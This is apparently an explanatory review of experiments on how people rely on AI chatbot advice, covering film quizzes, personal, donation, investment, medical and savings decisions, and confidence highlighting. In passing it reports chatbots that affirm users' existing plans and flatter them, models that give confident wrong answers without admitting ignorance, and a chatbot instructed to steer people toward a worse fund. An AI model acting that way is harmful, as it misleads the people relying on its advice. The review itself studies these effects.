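| Figure in the article | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% | Study 1b |
| Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% | Studies 2 to 4 combined, groups without stakes |
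| Confidence rose from 30% to 76% | Study 2, groups without stakes |
| With incentives, 8% said "I don't know" | Study 3, group with AI and stakes |
| With incentives, accuracy was 16% | Study 3, group with AI and stakes (the average over Studies 2 to 4 is also 16%) |

The numbers are accurate, but they come from different groups of people. The 44% is the highest rate of suspension in any of the studies. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, suspension without stakes fell from 17% to 1%. The Next Web also wrote that incentives raised willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%, but the 3% comes from Study 1b and the 8% from Study 3. Within Study 3, the rise was from 2% to 8%.

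*AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, then repeated the figures 44% to 3% and 27% to 9% as though they came from one comparison.

### Was it sensible to defer?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in suspension "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They couldn't see which model they were using, and the procedure gave them no way to find out that it was failing. Many had presumably used chatbots that answer questions about popular films quite well. In Fok and Weld's terms, their reliance was a mistake when graded by outcome but may have been appropriate when graded by strategy.

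The payment rule lets us check whether people acted sensibly on what they believed. Answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, and someone with a 73.5% chance of being right can expect to earn 4.7 cents by answering, so declining would have been odd given that belief. The rise in confidence is therefore enough to explain the fall in suspension, but it is still unclear whether people had good reason to be so confident.

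Marcoccia and colleagues think not, because people normally give others' advice too little weight, and advice that contradicts their own belief usually lowers their confidence. Here people gave up right answers for wrong ones and felt surer. But most of them probably had only weak beliefs to begin with, since average confidence without AI was 30. People who can barely remember a film should give nearly all the weight to a source that seems well informed about it. The case against deferring is stronger for those who clearly remembered the red and white uniforms and still typed "blue". Nobody knows how many people did this, because participants did not answer before seeing the advice.

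The effect of money is better evidence that people weren't just deferring sensibly to the AI. If they had followed it only because they thought it knew more than they did, 10 cents should not have changed their minds. Some of them evidently had doubts or memories that they didn't use until a wrong answer cost them money. Even so, their behaviour may have been reasonable, because trying to recall a turtle's colour is not worth the effort when nothing depends on it.

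Marcoccia and colleagues suggest studying whether people suspend judgment more often after learning how language models fail. That would help settle the matter, as would telling participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments the chatbot's true accuracy.

### Newer models on the same questions

The researchers also put the six questions to three newer models in July 2026. By their answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each missed only the question about Monica's vehicle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly right on three. It gave the turtle a purple shell, named the right make but the wrong model of car, and replied that the pirate ship in the *Asterix* question has a different figurehead in each album. Each model answered each question only once, so the results give little basis for ranking the three, but they do show that Step 3.5 Flash was an unusually bad adviser.

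The drop in accuracy from 27% to 9% is therefore weak evidence of how current chatbots affect people's accuracy. A participant who copied GPT-5.5's answers and never said "I don't know" would have scored 83%, far above the 27% for people working alone. On these questions, copying gives higher accuracy than answering alone if the AI is right more than about 27% of the time. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is about 47%, because people working alone avoid some losses by declining to answer.

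People may also adopt whatever answer a better model gives, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that was usually right. If they do, the harm will be limited to the questions those models get wrong, but there are still many of these. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% correctly.

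How a model responds to questions it can't answer matters as much as how many of them there are. Some AI products now answer "I don't know", although The Next Web wrote that they never do, and the 18 recorded answers from Step 3.5 Flash contain no admission of ignorance. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model doesn't get right and measures how often it gives a wrong answer rather than declining or answering in part. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and the next lowest was 11%. On such questions, someone who copied a model with a low rate would often be copying "I don't know".

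## Personal advice that people act on

The experiments so far used questions with an answer key. People also ask chatbots what to do about a sore back, a dull job or a quarrel with a partner, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, followed up weeks later with people who had received personal advice from GPT-4o. About three quarters said they had followed it. This is good evidence that people take such advice seriously, but much weaker evidence of overreliance, because hardly any of the advice was demonstrably bad and many people might have done the same thing without it.

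### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In July 2025, the institute's researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

In eight of the groups, people discussed a problem from their chosen topic. These groups differed in three features of GPT-4o's hidden instructions, which the researchers combined in every possible way:

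- whether the instructions emphasised safety
- whether they asked for specific, actionable advice or general advice
- whether they included the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers

The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest instead. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned for a second session and reported whether they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Giving GPT-4o the participant's personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two features made no clear difference.

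Of the people who discussed health, 73.0% reported following the advice, compared with 70.5% of those who discussed relationships and 64.8% of those who discussed careers. All three figures are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers presumably counted participants differently in the two analyses.

GPT-4o also gave advice to the comparison group, who talked about their hobbies, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The 16-point difference therefore shows that people report following personal advice more often than hobby advice. Measuring how much the advice changed what people did would require a group with the same problems and no advice.

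The measure is also coarse. A 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and someone who followed only the easiest one could honestly say she had followed the advice.

### How good the advice was

Luettgau and colleagues built an automatic check on the advice to keep participants safe. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rated sample answers from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), based on how far the answers departed from accepted good practice. The researchers trained a small language model on 6,274 of these rated answers and used it to check every message GPT-4o wrote in the study. If the small model flagged a message, the system withheld it and generated a new one.

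The researchers later read the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one. Instructing GPT-4o to emphasise safety did not clearly reduce the number.

These rates are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers reviewed only the messages the filter flagged and did not count any harmful ones it missed. In tests, the filter separated safe from harmful answers with 96% accuracy, but those tests left out the middle of the scale, where answers are hardest to judge. The experts also often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but the researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples before training the filter.

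Advice that endangers no one can still be poor. If a chatbot tells a job seeker to send the same cover letter to 50 employers, she may do worse than if she had never asked.

The main difficulty in studying advice with no known right answer is that researchers can count how many people rely on it but can identify overreliance only where they can judge the advice to be bad. In this trial, the filter removed the advice that failed the researchers' own standard, so by that standard participants had almost no opportunity to overrely. Removing the filter, even if it had been ethical, would not have helped much, because 22 affected people are too few for a precise estimate. If three quarters of them had followed the harmful advice, the 95% interval for that proportion would have run from roughly 55% to 90%.

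The trial can't measure underreliance either, because participants who did not follow the advice may have ignored sound suggestions or had good reasons to reject them. If harmful advice was as rare as the check suggests, following the advice was probably reasonable in most cases, particularly when the suggestion was easy to try.

### Serious problems and high stakes

The researchers examined whether people are less likely to follow a chatbot's advice when the stakes are higher, as with advice about leaving a marriage rather than about sleep. GPT-4o graded how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was, and the researchers combined these grades into a single measure of stakes. People followed advice in the higher-stakes categories more than 60% of the time. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less often as the stakes rose,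 but its interval just included zero.

Luettgau and colleagues see a possible safety problem in this, because people did not seem to rely less on the AI when more depended on its advice. But relying on it as much would be a mistake only if high-stakes advice were worse or if people should have checked it more carefully. The trial found no sign that it was worse. It found no relationship between stakes and the number of harmful messages, though there were too few such messages to rule one out. The researchers also did not record whether people checked the advice with a doctor or a friend before acting on it, so those who followed it may still have been careful.

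The results for problem severity fit the researchers' interpretation less well. The researchers measured severity by combining participants' own ratings with ratings by GPT-4o. Participants were most likely to report following the advice when their problem was of intermediate severity, and least likely when it was very severe (62%). People may have been more cautious when the problem was serious, or the advice may have been harder to carry out within three weeks.

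None of these comparisons is randomised, because people chose their own problems and shaped the conversations. The same applies to the finding that younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice.

### Effects on well-being

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared.

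People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they had not. This was also true in the hobby group, so the difference may have little to do with the content of personal advice. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to act and to feel better. Averages could hide harm to a few people, so the researchers counted how many developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold or got noticeably worse. About 6% to 8% did, with similar rates in all groups.

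Access to personal information improved well-being a little at follow-up compared with impersonal advice, but not compared with talking about hobbies. Every group talked to GPT-4o, so the trial doesn't show whether discussing a problem with a chatbot is better than not discussing it. The trial provides some evidence that following the advice did not do widespread harm, at least after a single conversation with a filter.

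### Donations after a conversation

Researchers can get around the limits of self-report by observing a decision people make. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision beforehand with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. The preregistered experiment included 572 people after exclusions, about 150 of whom served as the human advisors.

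Participants rated the AI as more rational, convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors. The difference in trustworthiness was 0.92 standard deviations, which means that a random participant with an AI advisor would give a higher trustworthiness rating than a random participant with a human advisor about 74% of the time. The AI also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with 65 for the humans.

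Yet average donations did not clearly differ. They were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice.

The experiment was too small to show that the advice had no effect. The donations imply a 95% interval from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1 for the effect of AI advice compared with no advice. The smallest true effect that a study of this size would detect 80% of the time was about £8, more than a quarter of the average donation without advice. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no difference as weak to moderate.

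Average donations are also a poor measure of whether people follow advice. If an advisor persuades one person to give £20 more and another to give £20 less, both have followed the advice but the average stays the same. People in the two advice groups stated a preferred amount before the conversation, and this amount accounts for about two thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. So most people seem to have stayed fairly close to their preferred amount, although a few moved more than £50 away from it.

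This may be because the AI mostly agreed with them. It never challenged them outright, and it affirmed what they intended to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested a specific amount 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged only £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. An AI that fits its advice to what the user wants will have little effect on the decision, however much the user trusts it.

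The trust comparison has its own weakness, since only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. But the AI kept its advantage in trustworthiness when the researchers excluded the people who doubted this.

### Investments and the preferred advisor

In three experiments on investing, by contrast, people preferred human advisors but took the AI's advice about as much as theirs. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, published the experiments in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. More than 1,250 people took part and could win or lose real money, according to the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") (Antipov, 2026).

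Participants first said whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI. They then decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned advisor and could change the amount. Most preferred a human, but human and AI recommendations changed their investments to a similar degree. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human advisor but were no less influenced by the AI's advice.

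Before the paper came out, Musso (2023) presented what appear to be its first two experiments in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*. In the first, 138 people made 32 decisions each, and in the second, 578 people made 26 each. The average weight of advice (how far people moved towards it) was 43% in the first, within the range of averages that Bailey and colleagues found.

Participants preferred human advisors only slightly, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), with 50 as indifference. Musso (2024), in a conference abstract also called *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports that participants with strong preferences made more use of advice from the source they preferred. This is hard to reconcile with Antipov's summary that even opponents of AI listen to it about as much as to people. The early results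 better support the narrower claim that a mild preference for humans has little effect on how people use a recommendation once they have it.

One explanation is that people compare two advisors when they state a preference, but consider only the advice at hand when they decide whether to follow it. Someone can prefer human advisors and still think an AI's suggestion is sensible. In the second experiment, people's intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did. Aydin and Malle's *Dissociated Responses to AI* similarly separates judging the content of advice from judging its source, and finds that AI and human advice persuaded people equally.

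Preferences may matter more when people can choose whom to ask. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, but most preferred the professional when they could choose. Experiments that assign the advisor give chatbot advice even to people who would never ask for it.

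The evidence is mixed. The American Marketing Association's research summary *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that reports a strong "human superiority effect". Musso and Kappes also did not test whether the recommendations were good, so their experiments measure reliance but cannot show overreliance.

### Reported and observed following

The results of these studies look inconsistent, but they measure quite different things.

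| | Personal advice | Donations | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 572 | Over 1,250 |
| Measure | Own report after 2–3 weeks | Average amount donated | Change in the amount invested |
| Comparison | Conversation about a hobby | Human advisor or no advice | Human advisor |
| Result | 75.6% followed the advice, against 59.5% | No clear difference | Similar influence, with a 43% weight of advice in the first experiment |

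The 75.6% and the 43% could describe the same behaviour. Suppose an investor plans to put £100 into a fund, the AI recommends £200, and she settles on £143. Her weight of advice is 43%, but if asked three weeks later whether she followed the advice, she may well say yes.

Self-reports can also be wrong. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want. Such errors would normally inflate the rate, but people can also underestimate their reliance, as participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment did. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI investment advice, found that people with less investment experience felt markedly more influenced by the AI than experienced people did. They also moved further towards its advice, but that difference was smaller and not statistically significant. How influenced people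 feel is therefore at best a rough guide to how far they move towards the advice.

The kind of decision probably matters too. How to split £97 with a charity depends largely on what a person values, and an advisor can't know that better than the person deciding. An investor has more reason to think an advisor knows something she doesn't. Much personal advice lies between the two, because a chatbot may provide useful facts about insomnia but has only one person's account of a quarrel.

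The 75.6% probably also includes people who would have done the same thing without the advice, such as someone with knee pain who already meant to see a doctor. The investment experiments reduce this problem by recording each participant's decision before giving the advice. The personal-advice trial didn't record what people already planned to do, so it can't show how many would have acted the same way anyway.

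A chatbot that tends to agree with its users makes the problem worse, because its advice will often be what they already meant to do. The trial gives mixed evidence on how common this was. GPT-4o's overall tendency to please was not clearly related to whether people followed its advice, though they followed it more often after conversations with more flattery. They also followed it more often when it surprised them, which suggests they were not just carrying out their own plans.

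Researchers can measure the effect of advice on questions with no right answer by randomising what the AI recommends. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) does this for pension investments, varying the recommendation and measuring how much of the difference shows up in people's choices. If people advised to take more risk end up with riskier pensions than people advised to take less, the advice must have caused the difference, whatever they had planned before.

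### A financial choice with a right answer

To measure overreliance on financial advice, researchers need a choice in which one option is clearly worse. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better whatever happened. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that both funds tracked the same index and that the experiment involved 3,700 people.

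When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% without advice to 34%. When it promoted the better fund, that share rose by over 20 points. The bad advice seems to have had the larger effect in percentage points, but it could also mislead more people, since most would have chosen the better fund without advice. Bad advice reduced right choices by about 47% (30/64), while good advice reduced wrong choices by at least 55% (20/36).

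Human advisors paid to promote a fund also swayed people toward it, but significantly less than the chatbot did. In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's and told participants the bank could profit from their choice. This did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence, according to the researchers' university (University of Bayreuth, 2026).

These results show overreliance more directly than the personal-advice trial, because the researchers knew which advice was bad and had a comparison group that received no advice. But the chatbot was instructed to promote a fund, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot would recommend the worse fund. The choice was also unusually clear-cut. Most financial decisions depend on how much risk a person is willing to take, and bad advice about them is harder for both researchers and investors to recognise.

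## Chatbots compared with search engines and other sources

How much harm chatbots do depends partly on how well people do with the sources they would usually use instead, such as search engines, which can also mislead them. Three large trials by British researchers made this comparison without deliberately adding errors to the chatbots' answers. On political facts, chatbots informed people about as well as web search did. On medical scenarios, people with a chatbot did no better than people using their usual sources, partly because they disregarded correct advice from the chatbot. In a savings experiment, a chatbot did clearly worse than an ordinary web page, even though the researchers had checked everything it told people.

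### Political knowledge

After the British general election of July 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults and estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people that tested whether asking chatbots about politics leaves people worse informed. Only 1,147 took part in the comparison with search, while the other 1,711 all used GPT-4o with different hidden instructions.

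In the comparison with search, participants rated their agreement with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Eight statements were true and came from reports by think tanks of varied political leanings, and the other eight were false. Participants then researched two of the four topics using a randomly assigned tool, either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine. Afterwards everyone rated all the statements again, so the researchers could also measure how much ratings changed on the two topics participants had not researched.

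The researchers measured knowledge by how much more people agreed with true statements than with false ones. Doing research widened this gap by 0.26 units of their statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), which is very roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The gain was 0.02 units larger with chatbots than with search (−0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

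Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search increased knowledge to the same extent, but the interval for the difference is too wide to establish that. They had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Demonstrating equivalence would require the whole interval to lie within those limits, and it extends beyond both. If the average gain was 0.26, the gain from chatbots could have been anywhere from about 30% smaller to about two thirds larger than the gain from search. The trial does make it very unlikely that researching a topic with these chatbots left people worse informed on average than not researching it.

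The second comparison tested whether a chatbot instructed to take a side would leave participants less informed than ordinary GPT-4o would. Some participants used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever they already believed, and others used one instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version's effect on knowledge differed clearly from that of ordinary GPT-4o (a difference of 0.03, −0.06 to 0.12).

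The result for the persuasive version is less reassuring than it looks, because opposite effects could have cancelled out if GPT-4o argued for the true side only about half the time, as with the average donations in Maier and colleagues' experiment.

None of the chatbots in the main comparison could search the web, though most chatbots now can. Search engines now commonly show AI summaries, so a repeat of the trial would compare two much more similar sources.

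### Medical scenarios

The researchers chose the topics in the political trial, but someone with a worrying symptom has to work out what to tell the chatbot and what to do with its reply. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Researchers gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes two of the ten scenarios, one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and one about a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The researchers randomly assigned participants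 to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group that used its usual sources, such as online searches or their own judgment.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The table combines those results, as The Decoder reported them, with the participants' figures, as the Australian news agency AAP reported them.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
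|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | At most 34.5% | About 44% |

People with a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than the control group and were no better at choosing the next step. The trial produced 1,800 chatbot conversations. If each model had about 600, the 95% interval around a rate of 34.5% is about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The interval is somewhat wider in practice because many people had more than one conversation. Sampling error therefore can't explain a fall from about 95% to 34.5%.

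The drop in accuracy is much smaller for the next step, which matters more for a patient's safety. The three models chose it correctly 56% of the time on average, compared with about 44% for the people using them. Someone who gave the model every detail and followed its recommendation would still have been wrong more than four times in ten, so much of the poor performance on next steps came from the models themselves.

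### Where right advice was lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of scenarios when it had the full text, but according to VentureBeat it did so in only 65.7% of the transcripts of its conversations with participants. An even smaller share of participants' final answers, fewer than 34.5%, included a relevant condition.

The model often lacked information. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow a takeaway, but didn't say where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. The participant relied too much on the model, but the model was wrong partly because of how the participant had described the symptoms.

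Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, had two experts rate 12 conversations from the trial and found that the models rarely asked targeted questions. In one conversation, a user who had been in pain for months asked how urgent it was and whether they needed to be seen that day. A doctor would have asked where it hurt, but the chatbot replied that it could find no relevant information, and gave the same answer when the user repeated the question. The researchers picked the longest conversations, which may have been unusually difficult, so these examples don't show how common such failures were.

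Besides incomplete descriptions, inconsistent advice from the chatbot was a cause. AAP reports that when two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, GPT-4o told only one of them to seek help immediately.

The second loss is underreliance. People left out the relevant condition GPT-4o had named after at least 47% of the conversations in which it named one (31.2/65.7), even if every correct final answer came from such a conversation. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that the models often suggested the right diagnosis during a conversation but the person was no longer considering it by the end.

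This looks quite different from Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people who opened the chat usually followed its answer, right or wrong. But their chatbot gave one definite answer to each puzzle, while the medical chatbots often mixed good suggestions with bad ones. In one chat, a user playing the new mother got the reply that her symptoms were common in angina or a heart attack. Two messages later, the chatbot listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar without indicating which was most likely.

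When a chatbot suggests several conditions, a person can reject the right one without distrusting the chatbot. For example, someone who wrongly rejects gallstones and settles on indigestion relies too little on one suggestion and too much on another. Telling people to trust chatbots more would do little to prevent this, because they would still have to decide which suggestion to trust.

The strongest objection to the trial is that its participants were not ill. They had less reason to read carefully than a patient in pain, and if the chatbot asked about something the scenario left out, they had to guess. But the scenarios also made the task easier by laying out the relevant symptoms in advance. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues point out in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) that real patients may start with a vague complaint and not realise which facts matter.

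### A savings chatbot and a web page

People can also miss good advice because of how a chatbot presents it. In *Money talks*, a study from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) asked 9,305 British adults to choose a savings account for an imaginary customer. The customer could save £200 a month, didn't need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. Of the four account types, a regular saver was the right choice.

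One group read a page of questions and answers modelled on popular financial guidance websites. A second group had the same page and could also open a chatbot called MoneyChatter. A third group had only the chatbot. Each group had about 3,100 people, and the approximate intervals in the table are based on that size.

| Guidance | Chose the right account | Difference from web page (95% interval) | Opened the chatbot |
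|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 49% | – | – |
| Web page and chatbot | 48% | −1 point (−3.5 to 1.5) | 58% |
| Chatbot only | 37% | −12 points (−14.4 to −9.6) | 74% |

The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of at least 3.8 points, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm from adding the chatbot to the page. The 12-point loss from replacing the page is far larger than that minimum.

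A language model wrote MoneyChatter's messages in advance, the researchers reviewed them for accuracy, and participants could only click on three ready-made follow-up questions. The loss therefore probably has little to do with people following wrong answers.

Part of the gap arose because a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. But this can't explain all of it. If the people who did open it had matched the 49% for the web page, the rest would have had to choose correctly less than 3% of the time to bring the average down to 37%, whereas picking one of four accounts at random would give 25%. Even people who clicked on at least one follow-up question, who were presumably more interested than average, chose correctly only 40% of the time.

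Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's larger blocks of text were part of the problem, but they can't confirm this because the two versions differed in wording as well as layout. The chatbot-only group understood the accounts nearly as well as the web-page group, scoring only 2 percentage points lower on the comprehension questions, so participants seem to have had trouble applying the information to the customer.

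Participants who had been offered the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, so a survey of attitudes would have made the chatbot look successful.

The experiment is better evidence about replacing a good web page with a scripted chatbot than about asking ChatGPT where to put savings. People could ask a live chatbot directly about the customer's situation, but it could also give them false information that nobody had checked.

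### Newer models

Newer models are much more capable than the 2024 models in the political and medical trials. The regulator's text probably came from models that were no newer, since its companion project on simplifying financial terms used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Better models should make fewer mistakes themselves, but that may not help when people leave out symptoms or ignore the right suggestion.

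One remedy is for the model to lead the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version let users guide the conversation. The other four drew out more information, mostly by asking questions before giving a diagnosis, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

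The researchers counted the AI as accurate if its list of likely conditions included the diagnosis that users said they had received from a health professional. The comparison suggests that asking questions reduces the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. It doesn't measure the second, because it doesn't cover what people did with the AI's diagnoses.

Popular models don't reliably ask patients questions before giving advice unless someone instructs them to. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran four scripted patient conversations with each of three models: OpenAI's latest chat model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one script, a patient with diabetes who had skipped an insulin dose wrote that they were throwing up and wondered about food poisoning. None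 of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medication.

A short instruction to ask about urgent matters first reduced the 9 cases to none. The models were better at responding to dangers the patient mentioned than at asking about ones the patient hadn't. Even without the instruction, they corrected 8 of 9 unsafe plans, such as going to sleep and hoping to feel better, once the patient had stated them. Each model ran each script only once per condition, so these counts are a rough guide to how often such failures occur.

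### What an average can hide

The political trial shows that a chatbot's net effect can be harmless, or even good compared with not looking anything up. But people can overrely on a chatbot even when their average accuracy is no lower than with other sources. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly. People who use a search engine answer 70% of questions correctly, whether or not the chatbot gets them right. Chatbot users answer 72% correctly when the chatbot is right, but only 32% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 72 + 0.05 × 32 = 70%, the same as with search, even though they score 38 points lower than search users on the questions the chatbot gets wrong.

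Researchers can find this pattern only if they separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues did this in their experiments on product search. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects from a single study in which 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions with a model that was wrong on some questions. Luettgau and colleagues split their results by whether the statements were true, not by whether the chatbots judged them correctly. A chatbot can correctly reject a false statement or wrongly reject a true one, so their analysis doesn't isolate the chatbots' errors.

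The split also needs enough errors to analyse. A chatbot that is wrong about 5% of political claims would misjudge fewer than one of the trial's 16 statements on average. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the overall comparison with search much more precise, but they would still rate the same 16 statements. To measure the harm from rare errors, researchers would need hundreds of statements, or would have to choose ones the chatbot gets wrong, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with films.

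## Telling users how confident the AI is

A confidence signal is any wording, number, colour or refusal to answer that shows users how sure the AI is. If a chatbot marked its doubtful answers, people could check those and accept the rest. Experiments show that this can work, but in the clearest successes the researchers either matched the warnings to the errors or used an AI that was wrong half the time. The two largest trials, both from 2026, measured people's opinions and intentions rather than whether they followed wrong answers.

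### What a useful signal has to do

To be useful, a confidence signal has to track accuracy, so that the AI expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. Users also have to notice the signal, and it has to reduce reliance on wrong answers enough to make up for the right answers it leads users to reject.

The table illustrates this last requirement with invented numbers. An AI answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and anyone who rejects its answer picks the other option.

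| Invented example | No signal | Signal lowers both rates equally | Signal mainly affects wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate on right answers | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Follow rate on wrong answers | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Correct final answers out of 100 | 78 | 66 | 80 |

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a signal that lowers the follow rates on right and wrong answers by 20 points each prevents 4 errors per 100 answers but leads people to reject 16 right answers. In general, if the AI is right with probability *p*, a signal raises accuracy only if it lowers the follow rate on wrong answers by more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as it lowers the follow rate on right answers. That ratio is 4 for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time.

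If the AI is right only half the time, a warning helps overall as long as it reduces how often users follow wrong answers by more than it reduces how often they follow right ones. Experiments that plant errors in half the answers therefore make warnings look more helpful than they would be with a more accurate AI.

### Highlighting doubtful numbers

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring how often people miss an AI's errors when nothing marks them. Ninety American crowdworkers chose between two SUVs for a delivery business, five times in a row. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Participants were randomly assigned to look up the measurements with either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5.

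On the first four choices, people with the AI took about half as long as people with ordinary search, with no clear difference in accuracy (95% correct with the AI and 92% with search). The fifth choice included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of people with the AI chose correctly this time (95% interval 34 to 61), compared with 93% of people with ordinary search (76 to 98).

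Of the 51 people with the AI, 27 got a wrong answer to the last question, and all 27 followed it. The other 24 worded their queries in ways that produced right answers, and all chose correctly. Both groups in the experiment rated their tool as about equally reliable, so the people the AI misled probably didn't notice.

In the second experiment, 120 people made three such choices with an AI tool built on the older GPT-3. The third choice was again the error-prone one. One group saw plain text. Another saw each measurement highlighted in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red highlights.

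On the error-prone choice, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red only. Accuracy on the two easy choices was similar in all three groups, so the highlighting did not noticeably reduce reliance on right answers. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Average reliability ratings were between 3.8 and 4.1 out of 5 in every group, so a survey of trust alone would not have detected the effect.

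The strongest objection is that the researchers made the warnings unusually good. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first query about the third choice. Red highlights therefore appeared mostly where the model was likely to be wrong, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right number. In ordinary use, models can give wrong answers with high confidence and repeat an error when asked again. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, because right answers rarely had red highlights. With about 40 people per group, the 95% interval for the 32-point gain from using both colours runs from roughly 12 to 52 points.

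### "I'm not sure, but..."

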